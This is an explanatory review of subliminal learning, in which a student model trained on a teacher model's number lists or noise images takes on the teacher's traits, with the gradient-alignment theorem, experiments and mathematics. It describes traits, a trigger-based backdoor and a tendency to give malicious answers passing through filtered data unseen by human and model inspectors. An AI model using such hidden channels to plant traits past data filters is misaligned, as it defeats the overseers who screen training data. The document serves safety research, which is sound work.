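# Why a model trained on unrelated data from another model takes on its traits: theories and mechanisms

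## What is there to explain?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one AI model to another through training data with no evident connection to the trait. The teacher model produces the data, and the student model trains on it. In the best-known case, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained only on those lists begins to name the owl as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. Words like "love" are shorthand here for how often a model names the animal when asked.

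The effect has some practical importance. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write, filter and judge training data for other models, and a person who inspected a list of numbers for signs of owls would find none.

### How a language model is trained

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. It uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats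 the process.

The logits depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers used in the calculation. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If that was the second of the three tokens, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, changing θ to θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies more of these steps to a model already trained on a large amount of general text.

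The same weights produce both number lists and answers about animals. A training step that makes one number slightly more likely to follow another also slightly raises or lowers the probability of "cat" in reply to an unrelated question. So it is not surprising that training on numbers changes a model's stated preferences. A theory has to explain why these small changes add up to favor the teacher's preferred animal.

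### The number experiment

Many research groups have run some version of the following, often on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights.

The experimenter first places an instruction in the model's system prompt, the text that comes before any user message. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses an instruction for cats that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The model with this instruction is the teacher. The experimenter then sends it thousands of requests to continue a list of numbers. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the teacher is given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and has to add up to ten more values of at most three digits each. It continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.

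A filter then removes every reply that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. Blank and colleagues added a second filter, in which another language model reads each list and flags numbers associated with cats. The model's instructions mention 9, for a cat's nine lives, and the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. They kept 10,000 lists, a common size for this experiment.

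The student starts as a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about cats, and is fine-tuned on the surviving requests and replies. The experimenter then asks it for its favourite animal in 50 phrasings, including "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, collected 100 answers to each phrasing.

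Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested four animals in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The untrained model named the target animal about 5% of the time under its default system prompt and 98% of the time under the prompt that makes it love that animal. Successful students land somewhere between. In one run by Feng and colleagues, on a larger set of 25,800 lists, the student answered "cat" 87% of the time. The one-word questions can also miss a transfer. The same group found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but still bring their animal into replies to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Careful versions of the experiment also train a control student on lists from the uninstructed model, since number training of any kind might shift the answers.

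Three choices in this set-up vary from study to study, and the competing explanations lean on them heavily.

Experiments differ in how the teacher gets its trait. The teacher just described is prompted, so it has the original model's weights and only its context differs. A fine-tuned teacher gets the trait from further training, which changes its weights, and the experimenter can then leave the instruction out. Cloud and colleagues obtained transfer from both kinds, according to Hu and colleagues, though later work has mostly used prompted teachers. With a fine-tuned teacher, the student could be following the teacher's move away from the original weights. A prompted teacher has made no such move for the student to copy, yet training still changes the student's weights in a way that gives it the trait.

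Experimenters also choose how much of the student can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Most subliminal-learning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, giving W₀ + (α/r)BA. Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r, the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8, a common setting, adjusts 64,000, and the resulting change to the matrix has at most eight independent directions.

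Studies also differ in what the student imitates. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is a form of distillation. In the number experiment, the student sees only sampled tokens, the text the teacher happened to write. A student can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gave at each position to every possible next token, or to the few dozen most likely ones, which carry far more information. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that no model could have met before, and had it continue lists of words. After a student was trained to match the teacher's top 32 probabilities on such text, its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The predictions of a student trained on the sampled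 words explained none of the variance, although that student did learn the format of the answers.

Using full probabilities also makes it harder to claim that the data is unrelated to the trait. A teacher that likes bears may give "bear" slightly more probability within a text that never mentions one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison between teacher and student probabilities, and transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. Results from full probabilities are therefore weaker evidence of a hidden channel than results from bare numbers, unless the experimenter masks the related tokens, as Dubiński and colleagues did.

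### The observations

The first fact to explain is that the trait survives filtering. Screening the data for format, keywords or numerical allusions still leaves enough to pass the trait to a student. Both people and language models fail to see the trait in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that the original investigators asked other language models to judge the teachers' outputs, and also placed the outputs in a model's context instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the trait.

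Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. In the original experiments, according to Dubiński and colleagues, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. More recent work suggests that this dependence is a matter of degree. Tang and colleagues trained many students in the small Pythia family and counted how often a student's probability for the target animal exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same model, and in 19% when their starting weights and order of training data differed. These results are hard to reconcile with an explanation that makes a shared start either strictly necessary or irrelevant.

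Some traits pass and others do not, for no obvious reason. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) count 7 successes among 18 animals in the original Qwen results. Cats, bears and penguins are among the successes, and dogs and lions are among the failures. Nief and colleagues credit the same original work with only four animals, so deciding whether a weak effect counts as transfer evidently takes judgement. The result also depends on training time. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer for peacocks after two passes over the data, but clear transfer after ten.

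More kinds of traits can also transfer than the early work on favourite animals suggested. Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60% by training it on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. They also transferred part of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names.

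The trait a student acquires can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours, cities or animals, and measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 rose. Data from a teacher that favoured emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in 25% of 900 such tests, compared with about 3% expected by chance, and some other trait gained more in the remaining 75%. The data seem to transmit a preference for a group of related traits and, less sharply, for the teacher's specific trait.

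Shuffling the numbers in the teacher's lists weakens transfer, and in the work that Hadley and Gultepe cite, it eliminates transfer. Training settings and prompts can also determine whether the effect appears. Feng and colleagues got 3% from full fine-tuning on the same 25,800 lists that produced the 87% student, and Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt at test time often removes the preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar effect in small image classifiers, where a student that has never seen a handwritten digit or a digit label can learn to recognise digits from a teacher's outputs on other images.

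### What would count as an explanation

A complete explanation must show three things: where the signal is in the data, how training turns that signal into a change in the weights, and why this change alters behaviour that has nothing to do with numbers. Zhao and Zhong instead divide the process into two stages, in which the teacher leaves a statistical trace and the student then acquires the trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns students that learn from a judge's scores, divides it into four: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

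There is now little doubt that the data contains a signal. Hu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the model and with unlimited unfiltered data, the system prompt that generated a teacher's outputs predicts them better than any other prompt. Their measurements on real, filtered lists are consistent with this, with an average loss of 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 under the prompt that had produced the lists. They then built a procedure that searches for a prompt to fit a set of lists, and in 18 of 20 runs it returned one that named the right animal. A separate question is which parts of the lists carry the signal, and the natural test is to delete the suspected parts and see whether transfer stops.

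The second part is harder than it looks, because a student may not change even when the signal in its data is readable. Hu and colleagues' procedure also recovered the teacher's trait from lists that had not changed the student at all, and some of those students acquired the trait once the group altered how they were trained. Many different weight changes would also fit the same 10,000 lists, including ones that simply memorise them. We still have to explain why gradient steps arrive at a change that carries the trait.

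A general rise in the probability of the word "cat" would not be enough to explain the third part. Blank and colleagues observe that their student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, so what it has acquired behaves more like a preference than a habit of saying the word.

The candidate accounts are not all rivals, since several address only one of these parts:

- The gradient theorem of Cloud and colleagues holds that, when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step of imitation moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, under suitable conditions.
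- Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, trace the digit-classifier effect to compatible output heads, the last layers that turn internal activity into logits, and deny that closely matched starting weights are necessary.
- Zur and colleagues propose that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other.
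- Simon Schrodi and colleagues, as Blank and colleagues report, place the signal in rare divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens.
- Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.
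- *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* starts from log-linearity, the approximation that a model's log-probabilities are inner products of a vector for the context and a vector for the response, which would let many faint correlations add up to a trait.
- Hadley and Gultepe attribute the signal to meaningless, noise-like connections in the weights, which teacher and student share because they are copies.
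- Feng and colleagues suggest that the trait is a simple change to the student, and that training favours it when limits on the weights or a larger supply of data make complicated solutions costly.

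## Why does one imitation step move a student toward its teacher?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case of subliminal learning, in which a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on any loss, such as one that measures skill at reading digits or a liking for owls. The student then takes one small gradient step toward reproducing the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. According to the theorem, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and except in a special case it points partly in the same direction. The student therefore also improves slightly on the teacher's loss, even if its training data had nothing to do with that loss.

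The directions here are in weight space, where a change to a model's weights is a list of numbers, one for each weight. The inner product of two changes a and b, written a·b, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is larger. Two changes point "partly in the same direction" when their inner product is positive.

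### The proof

Brockers and colleagues reproduce the argument for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Call the shared starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's change Δ, so that the teacher ends at θ₀ + Δ. For a given input, let f(θ) be the list of outputs that the student has to match. A small change in the weights changes these outputs by a roughly proportional amount. The Jacobian J is the matrix of the proportions: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with weight j, at θ₀. The teacher's outputs are then

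f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ.

The student starts from the same weights, so the same J describes it. After a change δ, its outputs are about f(θ₀) + Jδ. The starting outputs cancel in the comparison, and the imitation loss is

L = ½|Jδ − JΔ|².

Before its first step the student has δ = 0, and the gradient there is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A gradient step with learning rate η goes the opposite way:

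δ = ηJᵀJΔ.

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δ·δ = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|².

This inner product is the squared length of JΔ, so it cannot be negative. JΔ is, to first order, the change that the teacher's training made to the matched outputs, so the inner product is zero only if that change is zero. With a batch of inputs, the student follows the average of JᵀJΔ over the batch, and the inner product becomes an average of squared lengths, which is zero only if all of them are zero. Brockers and colleagues argue that with random noise as input, the inner product is almost surely nonzero.

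The proof does not depend on what the inputs contain. A photograph, a list of numbers and a square of random pixels each have their own J, but |JΔ|² is non-negative for all of them. The student also does not have to match the outputs used to train the teacher. In the digit-classifier experiments, it matches auxiliary logits, which are extra outputs that don't represent any digit, and J is the Jacobian of those logits. The choice of inputs and outputs affects the size and direction of the student's step, but it cannot make the inner product negative.

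### The effect on the teacher's loss

A positive inner product with Δ does not yet mean that the student acquires the trait. For that, the theorem needs its assumption about how the teacher got to θ₀ + Δ. Let L_T be the loss the teacher trained on, and suppose it took a single gradient step with learning rate ε. Then Δ = −ε∇L_T(θ₀), or equivalently ∇L_T(θ₀) = −Δ/ε. To first order, the student's step changes the same loss by

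∇L_T(θ₀)·δ = −(1/ε)Δ·δ = −(η/ε)|JΔ|².

So the teacher's loss falls for the student too, although the student never had access to it. This first-order approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) gives the next term of the expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. This term shrinks in proportion to η², while the first-order decrease shrinks in proportion to η, so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever JΔ is not zero.

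*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* follows the same chain of reasoning through to the student's answers. Let C be the Jacobian of the digit logits on an image the teacher trained on, and g the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to those logits. The teacher's step is Δ = −εCᵀg. Substituting this into the student's step, the student's own digit logits for that image change by

Cδ = −ηε(CJᵀ)(CJᵀ)ᵀg.

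A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can stretch or flatten a vector but cannot turn it more than 90 degrees. The digit logits therefore move partly along −g, the direction of the correct answer. The matrix CJᵀ combines each weight's effect on the digit logits with its effect on the auxiliary logits. If no weight affected both, CJᵀ would be zero and nothing would transfer.

For an image that the teacher did not train on, the Jacobian on the left is not C, so the product loses its symmetry and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore covers only the teacher's training loss.

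If the teacher trained for many steps, its Δ is a sum of gradients from different points and need not be parallel to the gradient at θ₀. The student's step still has a non-negative inner product with Δ, because that part of the proof holds for any small Δ, but it may no longer lower L_T. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* therefore calls the single step an idealisation.

### An example with two weights

For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at zero. The teacher's training moves them to (2, 1), so Δ = (2, 1). The student has to match a single output, the first weight minus the second, so J = (1, −1). The teacher's output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the student's is 0.

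The student can raise its output by raising the first weight, lowering the second, or both. Gradient descent does both, by equal amounts. With JΔ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the step is 0.1 × (1, −1), which moves the student to (0.1, −0.1). The step's inner product with Δ is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, as the formula predicts. The distance to the teacher falls from √5 (2.236) to √4.82 (2.195), even though the student's second weight went down while the teacher's went up.

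Suppose the first weight controlled how much the model liked owls and the second how well it played chess. The student would come to like owls slightly more and get slightly worse at chess, even though both increased in the teacher. If the teacher had trained on a single loss that rewarded both in the proportion 2 to 1, the student would still improve on that loss. The theorem describes movement toward the teacher's shift as a whole, so individual behaviours can still move away from the teacher's.

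More steps on the same input would not fix this. The student would approach (0.5, −0.5), where its output equals the teacher's exactly, so training would stop there. Most of the teacher's shift was along (1, 1), but training on this input can't reproduce that part because raising both weights equally leaves their difference unchanged. A second input can help. If the output there is the sum of the two weights, its Jacobian is (1, 1), and the average step over the two inputs is 0.1 × (2, 1), exactly along Δ. Varied data therefore affects how closely the student's step follows Δ, even though the theorem holds for any single input.

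Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured this sort of blindness in trained networks. They trained a base network on two tasks, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The teacher was a copy that they trained further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student was another copy, trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Each student and teacher started from the same weights, but the results varied widely by type of network. Students with a small convolutional architecture picked up almost none of the swap. Narrow ordinary networks confused trousers and sandals 41% as often as their teachers, and simulated quantum circuits did so 95% as often.

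To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen computed how much of the relevant part of the teacher's shift can be reconstructed from the digit outputs. They projected Δ onto the directions that affect the digit outputs, as given by J, then divided the projection's component along the gradient for the trouser–sandal swap by Δ's component along the same gradient. The fraction was about zero for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the narrow ones and 0.73 for the quantum circuits, which matches their ranking by amount of transfer. In the two-weight example the projection is (0.5, −0.5), and for chess, which depends only on the second weight, the fraction is −0.5. These experiments seem to me the clearest evidence that a shared start is not enough and that the matched outputs must also respond to the part of the shift that carries the trait.

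### Why the proof needs a shared start

The proof uses the common starting point twice, once to cancel the starting outputs and once to give teacher and student the same J. If the student starts elsewhere, at θ₀ + s, but still close enough for one J to describe both, the outputs no longer cancel. The student's step becomes ηJᵀJ(Δ − s), and its inner product with Δ is

η(|JΔ|² − JΔ·Js).

The second term can have either sign and can be larger than the first. Suppose the student in the two-weight model starts at (3, 0) instead of (0, 0). Its output is 3 and the teacher's is 1, so its first step, (−0.2, 0.2), lowers its output. This step reduces its distance from the teacher from 1.41 to 1.13, but the step's inner product with Δ is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. Although the student gets closer to the teacher's final weights, it moves against Δ, the change from the teacher's training that carries the trait.

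If teacher and student start from independent random weights, they have different Jacobians, J_T and J_S, so the squared length is replaced by ΔᵀJ_SᵀJ_TΔ, which can be negative. Their starting outputs also differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and imitation pushes the student to close that gap too. Hadley and Gultepe make a similar argument without the algebra, that a student can recover the bias behind a shift in the teacher's outputs only if it contains the same structures that turned the bias into the shift.

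Even a partial mismatch can break the guarantee. Brockers and colleagues kept the hidden layers of teacher and student identical and added random noise only to the student's auxiliary head, which produces the auxiliary logits. The student's step then contains a matrix of the form Jᵀ(P − rQ)J instead of JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the last hidden layer and r is the size of the noise relative to the head's original weights. P is symmetric and contributes a square as before, but Q is not symmetric and can contribute with either sign. For small noise, they derive an upper limit on the average cosine between the student's and the teacher's changes, which falls by a factor of √(1 + r²). Noise as large as the weights would therefore leave at most 71% of the original alignment. In their measurements, the first hidden layer followed this limit well, and the second lost alignment faster.

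None of this proves that transfer between different starts is impossible, since the effect can occur even where the guarantee doesn't hold. Experimental results are mixed. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, students with a different start stayed at chance, but Brockers and colleagues got transfer between different hidden layers when the output heads matched.

### Step sizes and optimizers

Real training departs from the theorem in several ways, most obviously in the number of steps. Kitkana and Arora stress that the theorem concerns gradients at the shared starting weights and does not guarantee any alignment later in the student's training. Brockers and colleagues paraphrase it as showing that every step moves the student closer to the teacher, which is correct only while the linear approximation holds and the steps are small. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 2 would move the student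 to (2, −2). The inner product with Δ would still be positive, but the distance to the teacher would grow from 2.236 to 3.

The teacher's shift also has to be small. Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate in the digit experiment without changing the student's. Student accuracy rose at first because a teacher that has learned more gives a stronger signal. It then fell once the teacher had moved very far from its starting point, which they attribute to the linear approximation no longer holding.

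The theorem also sets no lower limit on the size of the effect, so |JΔ|² can be positive but too small to matter. When Kitkana and Arora trained a digit classifier on auxiliary logits, the average cosine between the imitation gradient and the gradient of the teacher's loss was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in a network of that size, about 270,000 weights, typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The gradients were therefore aligned, but only weakly, and the theorem does not imply that students move straight toward their teachers. Whether such a weak alignment can add up to a large effect over many steps has to be tested by experiment.

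The theorem also assumes that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to how large that weight's gradients have recently been. This rescaling can break the theorem's guarantee. If it tripled the second weight's step in the two-weight example, the student would move to (0.1, −0.3), and the inner product would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. LoRA raises a similar problem because it lets the student move only in certain directions. If the first weight in the example were frozen, the student could only lower the second, which would move it away from the teacher.

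The theorem is an awkward explanation of the number experiment because Blank and colleagues found almost the reverse of what it would suggest. They recount that in the small networks of Cloud and colleagues, transfer worked with any optimizer and appeared after a single step of plain gradient descent. In three language models, however, students trained with Adam acquired the trait and students trained with plain gradient descent did not, even when their training loss was about as low. Blank and colleagues trace the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients overwhelm the rest. Another group reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it. These results do not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee an effect large enough to notice. But in language models the trait passes most reliably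 with Adam, which the proof does not cover.

### Sampled and filtered text

A language model's outputs are probabilities, and its student usually sees only the tokens the teacher sampled. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both facts. It (the paper) analyzes a simplified student, a frozen model in which training adjusts only one vector added to the internal activations, but the algebra is the same for weights.

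Consider first a student that matches the teacher's full probabilities. Let p be the starting model's probabilities for the next token, and J the Jacobian of its logits. The student's first step is proportional to FΔ, where

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F, known as the Fisher matrix, plays the part that JᵀJ had before. The inner product ΔᵀFΔ is the variance, over tokens drawn from p, of the change that Δ makes to their logits. A variance cannot be negative, so the guarantee carries over. It is zero only when the teacher's shift raises or lowers the logits of all possible tokens equally, which would leave the probabilities as they were.

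Sampling adds noise to this step without changing its average. Suppose the student gives some token a probability of 0.24 and the teacher gives it 0.25. Training on the teacher's full probabilities pushes the token's logit up in proportion to the difference, 0.01. Training on samples pushes it up in proportion to 0.76 when the teacher draws that token, and down in proportion to 0.24 when it draws another. The average is still 0.25 × 0.76 − 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.01, but each individual push is at least 24 times as large.

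Chen and colleagues show that after N independent tokens the noise in the average gradient has a covariance of about F/N. The gradient's inner product with Δ therefore has a mean proportional to q = ΔᵀFΔ and a standard deviation proportional to √(q/N), so the mean is √(Nq) times the standard deviation. If q were 0.0001, 10,000 tokens would make this ratio 1, and the first step would have a positive inner product with Δ about 84% of the time. With 40,000 tokens, this would rise to 98%. A typical experiment has 10,000 lists of about ten numbers, or at least 100,000 tokens, though tokens in the same list are not fully independent.

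A large dataset should therefore make the noise unimportant for the first step. Chen and colleagues found that, with many lists, the gradient from sampled tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from full probabilities. But both were poorly aligned with the teacher's actual vector, because the step follows FΔ and F exaggerates some components of Δ relative to others. When the group estimated F and partly reversed its effect, alignment improved for all five animals they tested. They used the known teacher vector to decide how strongly to reverse it, so the test supports their account of the distortion but doesn't provide a way to recover an unknown trait.

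The noise can matter a great deal once training continues past the first step. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on 260,000 texts written by a fine-tuned teacher with the same starting model, and the student failed to learn the random network from these sampled words. That setting is quite close to the theorem's, so the failure is a reason not to read the theorem as a prediction of success.

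When the data is filtered, the student no longer imitates the teacher's real distribution. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, deleted forbidden tokens from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Even if the teacher were identical to the student, training on such data would push the student away from the forbidden tokens. This push from the filter can have any inner product with Δ, so the theorem as stated does not hold for filtered data.

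A weaker version does hold when the student is compared with the control. If the control trains on the original model's replies to the same requests, passed through the same filter, it receives the same push away from forbidden text. Subtracting the control's first step from the student's cancels this push to first order. For each request, the inner product of the remaining step with Δ is again proportional to a variance, now the variance among the surviving replies of the change that Δ makes to their log-probabilities. A filter could reduce this to zero only if the teacher's shift had multiplied the probability of every surviving reply by the same factor. Removing lists that mention cats or contain the number 9 is far from enough to meet that condition. This explains why the signal survives filtering, at least in the theorem's setting.

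The same reasoning applies when a student matches only some of the teacher's probabilities. Leaving out the others removes terms from a sum of squares, so the sum still can't be negative. Matching fewer probabilities doesn't necessarily weaken the transfer either. Tang and colleagues found that a small student picked up a preference for bears more strongly when it matched only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position than when it matched all 50,304.

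### Teachers whose weights never moved

The theorem's most serious gap is in the case of a prompted teacher, where Δ = 0. Taken literally, the formula predicts a step of zero. The student does receive a gradient, because the instruction changes the teacher's outputs, but the theorem does not cover that gradient.

The proof might be repaired by replacing the instruction with a change in the weights that has the same effect. If some small shift Δ* made the model answer without the instruction as it now answers with it, the proof would hold with Δ* in place of Δ. But Δ* must reproduce the instruction's effect on both number lists and questions about animals. Many shifts could reproduce only the effect on number lists, and we couldn't distinguish them from a shift that reproduces both effects by looking at number lists alone. Blank and colleagues' steering vector is one candidate for a single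 simple change that reproduces both.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a first-order account for prompted teachers. It starts from a reply's preference gap, which is the reply's log-probability under the trait instruction minus its average log-probability under several neutral instructions. A list with a log-probability of −50 under the owl instruction and an average of −52 under the neutral ones has a gap of 2. The average gap over the lists the prompted teacher writes equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution and the neutral ones, a measure of how much distributions differ. This divergence is never negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the distribution at all. The teacher's data is therefore tilted toward the trait on average, though any single list can be tilted the other way.

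The second half of the argument measures how far the student, given only its default prompt, moves along a trait direction. Under the log-linear approximation, this direction is the difference between the vector for the trait instruction and the average vector for the neutral ones. Each training example contributes its gap times a nonnegative factor, plus a remainder that the gap does not explain. If the sum of the gap terms outweighs the sum of the remainders, the student ends up further along the trait direction.

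This result is much weaker than the original theorem, where the sign of the overlap followed from the algebra, because it depends on the remainders being small and the derivation doesn't show that they are. Liu and colleagues tested the connection on 1,000 examples at the start of training, comparing each example's gap with how far one step on that example moved the student along the trait direction. For a preference for owls, the correlation was 0.09 in a Qwen model and 0.05 in a Llama model, and for a tendency to give malicious answers it was 0.18 and 0.27. Movement calculated from the gradients gave almost the same correlations as measured movement, so the first-order approximation seems sound. The gap is only weakly related to the movement, so a list that the owl instruction makes more likely is only slightly more likely than another to push the student toward owls. The relation was much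 stronger when they divided the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was then 0.77 to 0.85, though averages over groups hide most of the variation between single lists.

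## How can a digit classifier learn from noise?

Cloud and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a small image classifier. The student learns to recognise handwritten digits, although it trains only on random pixels and only to match a few teacher outputs that don't stand for any digit. The experiment involves no prompts, sampled text or filter, so it comes much closer to the conditions of the theorem than the number-list experiments do. Brockers and colleagues needed only two to five minutes on four processor cores for each run.

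The blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) points to a precursor, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in which a student learned to recognise a digit that was missing from its training images. It was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits, so a picture of an 8 could still teach it something about 3s. In the newer experiment, the student gets neither digit images nor digit probabilities.

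### The experiment

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Kitkana and Arora's network passes the 784 pixel values through two hidden layers of 256 units, which together form the network's body. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two output heads take the last hidden layer's outputs. The class head produces ten logits, one for each digit, and the auxiliary head produces three more that have no meaning.

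The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The experimenter draws random starting weights and gives the teacher and the student identical copies.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits for five passes. The loss depends only on the ten class logits, so nothing rewards any particular value of the auxiliary logits.
3. The experimenter makes 60,000 noise images, in which every pixel is an independent random number, and runs the teacher on them.
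4. The student trains on the noise images for five passes, about 300 gradient steps, to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits after a softmax. Its class logits play no part.
5. The student then classifies the 10,000 test digits. Its answer is the digit with the highest class logit.

Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Their scores ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%, with a standard deviation of 10.48 points. The average agrees with the original result, which Blank and colleagues report as over 50% with three auxiliary logits. Because scores vary so much between seeds, a comparison of two single runs is weak evidence.

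### What the student copies

Training doesn't change the weights of the teacher's auxiliary head, because the teacher's loss doesn't depend on it. The head's outputs still change, because training changes the body that feeds it. For a given noise image, any change in the teacher's auxiliary logits therefore comes entirely from learning digits. The student starts with the same head and body that the teacher had before training, so to match the new logits it has to change its body, its auxiliary head or both.

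The images can be noise because a hidden unit applies the same weights to every image. Any two points on a straight line are enough to find its slope and intercept. Similarly, the auxiliary logits on many random images constrain the weights of the body. To the extent that the student's weights match the teacher's, its hidden units will also respond to a real 7 as the teacher's do.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, which calls the auxiliary logits "ghost outputs", froze parts of the student to find where the change happens. Its network has one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary logits. A normal student reached 75.16% accuracy, and a student that could change only its body reached 73.11%. A student that could change only its auxiliary head stayed at 8.37%, the same as an untrained network, because neither its body nor its class head had changed. Blank and colleagues instead let the student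 adjust only its biases, and accuracy stayed close to 10%. So shifting each unit by a constant is not enough, and the student has to change the weights that connect the layers. For this reason, they do not extend their steering-vector account to small classifiers.

It is less obvious why the student's class head can use the result. No gradient reaches that head during training, so it still has its random starting weights at test time. The teacher's class head did train, and if its weights had changed a lot, the student's would no longer match them.

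Brockers and colleagues explain why the class head usually changes little during training. Each digit has its own vector of weights in the class head, and in a wide layer ten random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Early in training, the hidden activations for different digits are mixed together, so the gradient doesn't push the class vectors strongly in any particular direction. The gradient on the activations is clearer, and it pushes those for 7s along the vector for 7 and away from the other nine. By the time the digits have separated, the gradient on each class vector mostly lengthens it without turning it. The teacher's other layers have in effect adapted to a random class head, and the student has a copy of that head.

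### The cross-task kernel

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* explains how a correction to the auxiliary logits reaches the class logits. In the previous section, the student's first step changed its class logits for a digit by −ηε(CJᵀ)(CJᵀ)ᵀg. Here g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to those logits, C is the Jacobian of the class logits on the digit, and J is the Jacobian of the auxiliary logits on the noise image. The matrix CJᵀ is the cross-task kernel, and in this network it splits into three parts.

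Let φ be the list of activations, or features, in the last hidden layer. The class logits are W_C φ and the auxiliary logits are W_A φ, where W_C and W_A are the weights of the two heads. (Biases in the heads make no difference here.) Let G(x) be the Jacobian of the features on image x with respect to the weights of the body. Then for a digit x and a noise image u,

CJᵀ = W_C K W_Aᵀ, where K = G(x)G(u)ᵀ.

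K is the feature kernel, whose entry in row i and column j measures how much feature i rises on the digit when a gradient step raises feature j on the noise image. No weight in either head affects the other head's logits, so the head weights add no term of their own to CJᵀ, and all of the transfer goes through the body.

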